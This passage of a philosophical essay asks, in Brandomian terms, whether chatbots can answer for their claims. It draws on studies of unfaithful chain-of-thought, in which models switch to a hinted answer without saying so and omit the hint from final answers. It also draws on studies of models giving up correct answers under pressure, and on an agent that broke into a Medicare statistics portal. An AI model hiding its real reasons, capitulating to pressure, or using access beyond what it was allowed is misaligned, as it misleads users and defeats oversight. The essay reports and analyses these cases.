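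Muhammad's criticism of the second reply is more convincing. Claude defended regulation by comparing AI companions to social media and dating apps, but did not explain why manipulating lonely people for profit calls for regulation rather than a ban. It also left its claim about free choice unchanged, though people choose less freely when a company manipulates them. Both points have an answer, since many countries regulate gambling without banning it, but Claude did not give it.

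One conversation can't show how often any of this happens. The same model might answer differently if given the same prompts again, and a different reader might list different commitments. Muhammad says the aim was not to build a benchmark. The method would be more informative if several readers applied it to hundreds of conversations, used true findings, and scored human and model answers without knowing which were which.

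### Do the claims fit together?

A model could handle each retraction well and still give different accounts of the same subject on different days. In *Explainability Through Systematicity*, Queloz (2025) asks for more than good individual explanations. His "hard" systematicity challenge is to build neural networks whose outputs approach a body of thought that is consistent, coherent, comprehensive and based on as few principles as possible.

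Queloz contrasts it with an older challenge from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. They observed in 1988 that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and doubted that neural networks could explain this. Queloz believes that recent progress has greatly weakened their challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) disagree in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They tested a well-known network that was supposed to have met the challenge, and found that it struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training.

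The difference between explaining a decision and being systematic matters to the people affected. Suppose a housing system rejects one applicant because her income is too low, and another with the same income because his savings are too small. Each explanation might sound fair on its own, but neither applicant could tell whether the system was treating similar cases the same way. Queloz compares this to the joke about a man who says that if you don't like his principles, he has others.

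Queloz finds that language models struggle with this demand, especially when the text is too long for them to process at once. They may also contradict in one conversation what they said in another. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) tries to repair such conflicts by using a logic program to find contradictions among a model's answers to related questions, then prompting the model to revise or weaken its latest answer or take back an earlier one.

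Queloz thinks that how systematic an AI system needs to be depends on what it is used for. A judge needs to see that a program applies its principles consistently, but someone who wants entertaining trivia may not care. This is sensible advice about design, but it can't settle who has rational standing, because a speaker who contradicts herself has done so whether or not her listeners care.

He also allows that a thinker need not achieve a fully coherent view, as long as it strives for one. This test is more reasonable because no human has a fully coherent view. A model that finds its own mistake during a long reply partly meets it, but an ordinary chatbot does not reconcile last week's conversations with today's.

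### The reasons a model gives

A model might explain why answer C follows from the laws of physics when it chose C because the prompt said that a professor favoured it. Researchers test for this by asking a question, recording the answer, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different answer. In the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, they count how often its explanation mentions the hint.

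Early results were poor. In 2023, researchers arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, but, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), their explanations never mentioned it. In 2025, another group found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

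Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a much larger test on 12 open reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, with 41,832 runs in total. A text hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and in 69.7% of those the model's working included an acknowledgement of the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do consistently better.

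How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged it 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of the time when it was attributed to a Stanford professor. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when models were told that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. An inferentialist would find this failure revealing, because a player who keeps to an answer on the grounds that she thinks she gave it before ought to be able to say so. Her listener may want to know whether she has any better reason.

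These figures depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. A second method of classifying the same cases put Young's overall rate at 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result, and Young suggests that his more explicit hints may partly explain the increase. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) counts even a remark that C "seems to be the expected answer" as an acknowledgement, though many readers would not.

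A model can also switch to the hinted answer by coincidence, in which case an explanation that doesn't mention the hint is accurate. *CRoS* (2026) makes such coincidences less likely by using open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly and hints that point to wrong answers.

Users may never see what a model writes in its working. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He suggests that the models suppress what they recognise. But he asked the models to select exactly one answer, so some final answers may have contained no reasons. Leaving out a reason is less serious than giving a false one, but a user who sees only the final answer cannot challenge the omitted reason.

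A reason can also be good even if it didn't produce the answer, as when the skin-lesion program cites a mole's irregular border. But anyone who gives a reason should reconsider their claim if the reason turns out to be false. Inferentialists therefore need another test, in which experimenters refute a model's reason and see whether it gives up the claim. A model that keeps the claim and gives a new reason each time has probably been making up reasons for something it would have said anyway.

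Planted hints are also unlike most of what influences a model in ordinary use. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short function for producing random numbers and said that the results ran from 2 to 9, when they ran from 2 to 11. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", although it did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

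The same names might mislead a programmer, who could then be surprised to learn what had caused her mistake. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the models improved even on kinds of prompt they had not trained on. This ability is useful to a speaker because it helps her tell a listener what her claim depends on. The researchers don't assume that it involves introspection, since a model could learn to predict its own behaviour as an outsider would.

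### Reports on inner states

Researchers can test whether a model is ever able to introspect by changing its internal state and asking what it notices. In Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenter adds the pattern of internal activity for a particular concept to the model while it is running. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when the concept was text in capital letters, one model described noticing something overly intense and high in volume. Lindsey concludes that models can report accurately on their own states but do so inconsistently.

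A report like this could be a side effect of the added concept, which might make the model more likely to write about loudness. *Latent Introspection* (2026) guards against one version of this problem by adding the concept during an early turn and removing it before asking the question. The text of the conversation is the same whether or not the researchers added a concept, so it contains no clue about which one they added. The models' answers still gave some information about which concept it was.

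Other results are less encouraging. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training can teach a model to make accurate reports that don't depend on the state they describe. Similarly, a man who knows he has an exam the next day could infer that he is nervous and say so, without noticing his nerves. Training the model on states that the researchers had altered made its reports more accurate.

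These experiments matter less to an inferentialist than the ones on retraction. To know what she is committed to, Alice has to remember what she said and work out what follows from it, which doesn't require observing anything inside herself. Philosophers who require self-consciousness have more reason to care about these experiments, but by self-consciousness they mean an awareness of judging, which a model could lack even if it noticed an added concept.

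### How people do on similar tests

People are often wrong about their own reasons too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned the pair's position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

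In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the photographs, handed people the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of these switches. One man explained that he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

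People also give way under pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched another, after a group of actors had given the same wrong answer. About 37% of the participants' answers matched the group's. People also do not always give up beliefs that depended on a refuted claim. In 1975 Lee Ross and colleagues told students that they were good at distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones, and later explained that they had invented the results. Many of the students still thought they were better than average at the task.

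These figures can't be used to rank people against models. The shoppers did worse at naming what had influenced them than any of Young's models, but an item's position on a table is easier to overlook than a sentence about a professor. Asch's participants faced a whole group and could see the lines for themselves, whereas Ma and colleagues' models faced one user. The human results do rule out a standard on which a speaker must always know her real reasons or revise her claims perfectly, since no shopper would meet it.

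Muhammad accepts that people might do badly on the test given to Claude, but replies that their failures happen within a practice that can correct them. A shopper who reads about the experiment can admit that she was wrong about why she chose the stockings, and her friends can remind her of that admission the next time she praises the quality of a pair on the right. A chatbot can make the same admission, but usually nobody can remind it in a later conversation.

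## What people, courts and companies do when an AI system is wrong

The shopper's friends can hold her to her admission because they treat her as bound by what she says. On Brandom's account, normative statuses depend on such treatment, so how people treat an AI system after it makes a mistake is evidence about its standing. Researchers can't get this evidence by testing the model alone.

*El valor normativo de la verdad en la práctica lingüística* (Jara Leyton, 2025) quotes Brandom's formula for this dependence: someone counts as having undertaken a commitment whenever it is appropriate for others to attribute it to her. The word "appropriate" allows for people being wrong about who is bound. If Carol mistakes Bob for his twin brother and demands that he repay a loan, her demand doesn't put Bob in debt. So people's reasons for holding someone to a claim matter, as well as the fact that they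 do it.

### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking. Employees later told Moffatt that passengers could not do this, and Air Canada refused a partial refund. Business Law Today reports that the airline eventually admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline's representative pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

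Moffatt claimed $880 from Air Canada before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The passage of the decision quoted in Sookman (2024), *Moffatt v Air Canada*, shows that the tribunal paraphrased this argument as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, though some reports attribute that claim to the airline itself. The tribunal called the suggestion remarkable. It held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was as responsible for what the chatbot told people as for the text on any other page.

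The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had negligently given misleading information through its chatbot, and that Moffatt lost money by relying on it. The tribunal also thought it unreasonable to expect visitors to check one part of a website against another, as Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* explains. In February 2024 it ordered the airline to pay a total of $812.02.

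In Brandom's terms, the tribunal gave the chatbot's statement the default entitlement of an ordinary claim, since Moffatt could rely on it without checking. But the tribunal attributed the commitment to the airline. This fits the proxy account of machine speech, because the airline had a policy on bereavement fares for the chatbot to explain.

Making the airline pay does not by itself show that the chatbot made no claim. If a ticket clerk had given Moffatt the same advice, Air Canada would probably have been liable too, and the clerk would still have made a claim. The tribunal went further, with little help from the parties, by comparing the chatbot to a static page instead of a clerk. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, notes that an employee represented the airline and that apparently neither side presented evidence about what kind of system the chatbot was.

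### Lawyers who cited invented cases

In 2023 two New York lawyers, Steven Schwartz and Peter LoDuca, represented a passenger suing the airline Avianca and relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. ChatGPT replied that the case was real and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. The judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000.

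Much as Bob did with Alice, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for its grounds, got an answer and repeated the claim. When the judge challenged him, he could not discharge his own responsibility by referring the judge to ChatGPT.

Fining Schwartz does not show that ChatGPT made no claim for him to pass on. The judge also fined LoDuca, who had not done the research but had signed what Schwartz wrote, and Schwartz can obviously make claims. A lawyer who signs a document has to check it, whoever or whatever produced it. The contrast between Schwartz and ChatGPT is more informative. Both supplied false information to someone else, but of the two, the judge questioned and punished only Schwartz.

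Damien Charlotin, who teaches AI and law at HEC Paris, maintains a public database of similar decisions. In 2025 it held 129 cases from 12 countries, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025). By 12 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. Some of those parties were not lawyers and some decisions imposed no sanction, so the total does not measure how many lawyers judges have punished.

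### An agent in the Medicare portal

An AI agent can do damage without saying anything false. Brandom treats actions as commitments too, so it also matters who answers for what an agent does.

In June 2026, OpenAI had an unreleased model research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the model then tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, and that early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records.

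The company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It told the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, by emailing an address where the public reports security problems. Agency staff noticed the message about 36 hours later.

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon began by apologising. Asked about the delay, he said that OpenAI had wanted to learn more before speaking to those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that people at the company had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He conceded that neither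 reason was good enough, and said the company would now report such incidents even with only partial information.

Kwon was playing the game of giving and asking for reasons. When the politicians challenged OpenAI's conduct, he gave its reasons, withdrew his defence when they proved too weak, and accepted what this meant for the company's future behaviour. Nobody questioned the agent, and Kwon spoke of agents as things that people can use "in an accidental way", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

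Leaving the agent out also made practical sense. Kwon remembered the company's decisions or could ask colleagues about them. A fresh copy of the model would have had no memory of what happened in June, and its account of why the agent had entered the portal might have been only a plausible guess. Investigators could learn more from the records of what the agent did.

In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to consider reforming the criminal law, and officials suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit this offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they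 "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Burke compares the model to a gun, but the proposed offence treats it more like a dangerous dog. A dog, unlike a gun, can engage in harmful conduct, and its owner has to answer for it. The Australian proposal therefore fits the view that a machine can act without being answerable for what it does. But it doesn't show that the view is right. Legislators would have good reason to hold the company responsible in any case, because the company can pay a penalty and change how it trains its models.

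### What the providers promise

Air Canada was held responsible for advice about its own fares. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot has less control over which subjects come up, and usually tries to avoid responsibility for what the chatbot tells people. In the terms of use that took effect in December 2024, OpenAI told users not to treat output as a "sole source of truth or factual information" and required them to check that it was accurate and suitable for their purpose. It also warned that output might be wrong and did not represent OpenAI's views.

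In November 2023, OpenAI promised to defend many of its business customers if they were sued for copyright infringement over what its models produced, and to pay the costs. It thereby accepted responsibility for whether the output infringed copyright, but not for whether it was true.

Warnings like these can matter in court. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for the company. Her reasons included OpenAI's warnings about errors and the fact that the journalist had not believed the output.

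With a warning of this kind, a company tells users not to give the output default entitlement. If they rely on it anyway, they do so at their own risk, and the company can say that it never asked them to. Yet companies also promote chatbots as a good way to find things out. We would think poorly of a consultant who advertised her expertise, charged for her advice and then told clients not to rely on it. The disclaimer shows that the provider is unwilling to be bound by the output, but it doesn't settle whether the provider ought to be. Neither answer to that question would make the chatbot bound instead.

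### Whether people blame machines

Psychologists have found that people outside courtrooms are more willing to hold machines responsible. In 2012 Peter Kahn and colleagues reported an experiment in which 40 students played a game with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which an experimenter secretly controlled. Each student had earned a $20 prize, but the robot wrongly insisted that they had not and refused to award it. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average they held it less accountable than a person but more accountable than a vending machine.

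In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran two experiments, each with 200 people, using short descriptions of bail decisions. Participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree for the same decision, and expected both to justify it. But they thought the humans had more responsibility for carrying out the task and making sure it went well.

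Expecting a justification is better evidence of standing in the space of reasons than blame is. People get angry at printers that jam, but they don't ask a printer why it jammed and then reconsider because of its answer. The experiments don't show, however, that people thought the program itself owed the explanation. A defendant who wants to know why he was refused bail may not mind whether the program or its developers explain the decision.

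People's attitudes to punishing machines also seem unsettled. In a separate study of more than 3,000 people, Lima and other colleagues found that participants wanted to punish AI systems that caused harm, even though they did not attribute mental states to the systems or think that punishment would deter them or give them what they deserved. Most of these participants were judging imaginary cases before they had used a chatbot like today's.

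Today's users constantly challenge chatbots, and many do so sincerely. This doesn't strictly conflict with what the courts do, since a customer can argue with a clerk and still seek compensation from the company. But the company can also hold the clerk responsible for what she said. She may have to explain herself to a manager, and she can apologise to the customer the next day. Air Canada planned to update its chatbot, just as it would have corrected a misprint.

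### Can recognition make a speaker?

People can make a piece of paper into money by recognizing it as money, and the paper doesn't have to do anything. Someone might hope that machines could become answerable in the same way, once enough people treated them as answerable.

In 1386 judges in Falaise, in Normandy, had a sow executed for killing a child. They treated her as answerable for what she had done, but she wasn't, because she could not understand the charge or reply to it. People can make something money by treating it as money, but they can't make something answerable that way unless it can do its part. It has to support its claims or give them up, and treat the result as binding on what it says next.

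So recognition has to be deserved, at least in the sense that whoever receives it has the relevant abilities. Jara Leyton gives the example of reporting muons, a kind of subatomic particle, in a cloud chamber. An observer is entitled to report them only if she has scientific training that the community recognises. The community gives her this authority because she can tell which tracks are muons. Giving the same authority to someone who couldn't tell would not make his reports any better.

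People who have a speaker's abilities but are not recognized as speakers are a harder case for Brandom. For much of American history before the Civil War, many states barred Black witnesses from testifying against white people. Those witnesses could answer for what they said as well as anyone. The courts' refusal to hear them was unjust, and it was no evidence that they lacked the standing to be heard. A Brandomian can accommodate this by relying on the word "appropriate", since it was appropriate to treat them as speakers whatever the courts did. But then the courts' treatment of chatbots cannot settle the chatbots' standing either, because we also need to know whether it would be appropriate to treat them differently.

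Brandom, following Hegel, also thinks recognition must be mutual. His chess player, for example, needs recognition from people whose judgement he respects. A user who holds a chatbot to its claim supplies only half of this mutual recognition. The chatbot would also have to recognise her as entitled to challenge it, and hold her to her own claims.

Some chatbots seem to respect a user's judgement when they point out a flaw in her argument. But a model that abandons a right answer whenever anyone asks "Are you sure?" does not, because respecting someone's judgement requires being able to tell her good objections from her bad ones. The Llama models that gave way readily under pressure did not give users this kind of recognition, however polite their replies were. The models that improved their answers when they had room to reconsider came closer.

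Jara Leyton doubts that present systems can deserve recognition, for two reasons. One is that algorithms are causally determined, which is a poor reason because human brains may be too. The other concerns what speakers risk. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers believe the boy at first because he has learned to talk and can recognise a wolf. He loses their trust by lying, and has to go on living among them without it. Bots on social media receive the same initial trust, but whoever runs them can close one account and open another without penalty.

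The second reason also applies to chatbots. A company can retire a model with a bad reputation and release its successor under a new name. The company's own reputation still suffers, which gives it a reason to improve its products, but this is another way the company answers for the model. To make the model itself more answerable, engineers would have to give it a lasting identity and a record of its claims, so that a user could return with an objection and have the correction apply to later conversations.

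Jara Leyton also points out that norms survive only if people recognize them. If people get used to speakers who never have to justify anything, they may stop demanding justifications from one another. This is a reason to be cautious about treating chatbots as answerable before they can do what answerability requires. He thinks whether AI systems are conscious is a less interesting question than under what conditions we could genuinely treat them as normative agents, and what would follow if we did.

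An AI system may be able to meet some of the duties that follow from a wrong claim but not others. If Air Canada's chatbot had kept a lasting record of its claims, it could have withdrawn its advice when Moffatt complained and told the next passenger the correct rule. But it had no money, so Air Canada would still have had to pay the $812.02.
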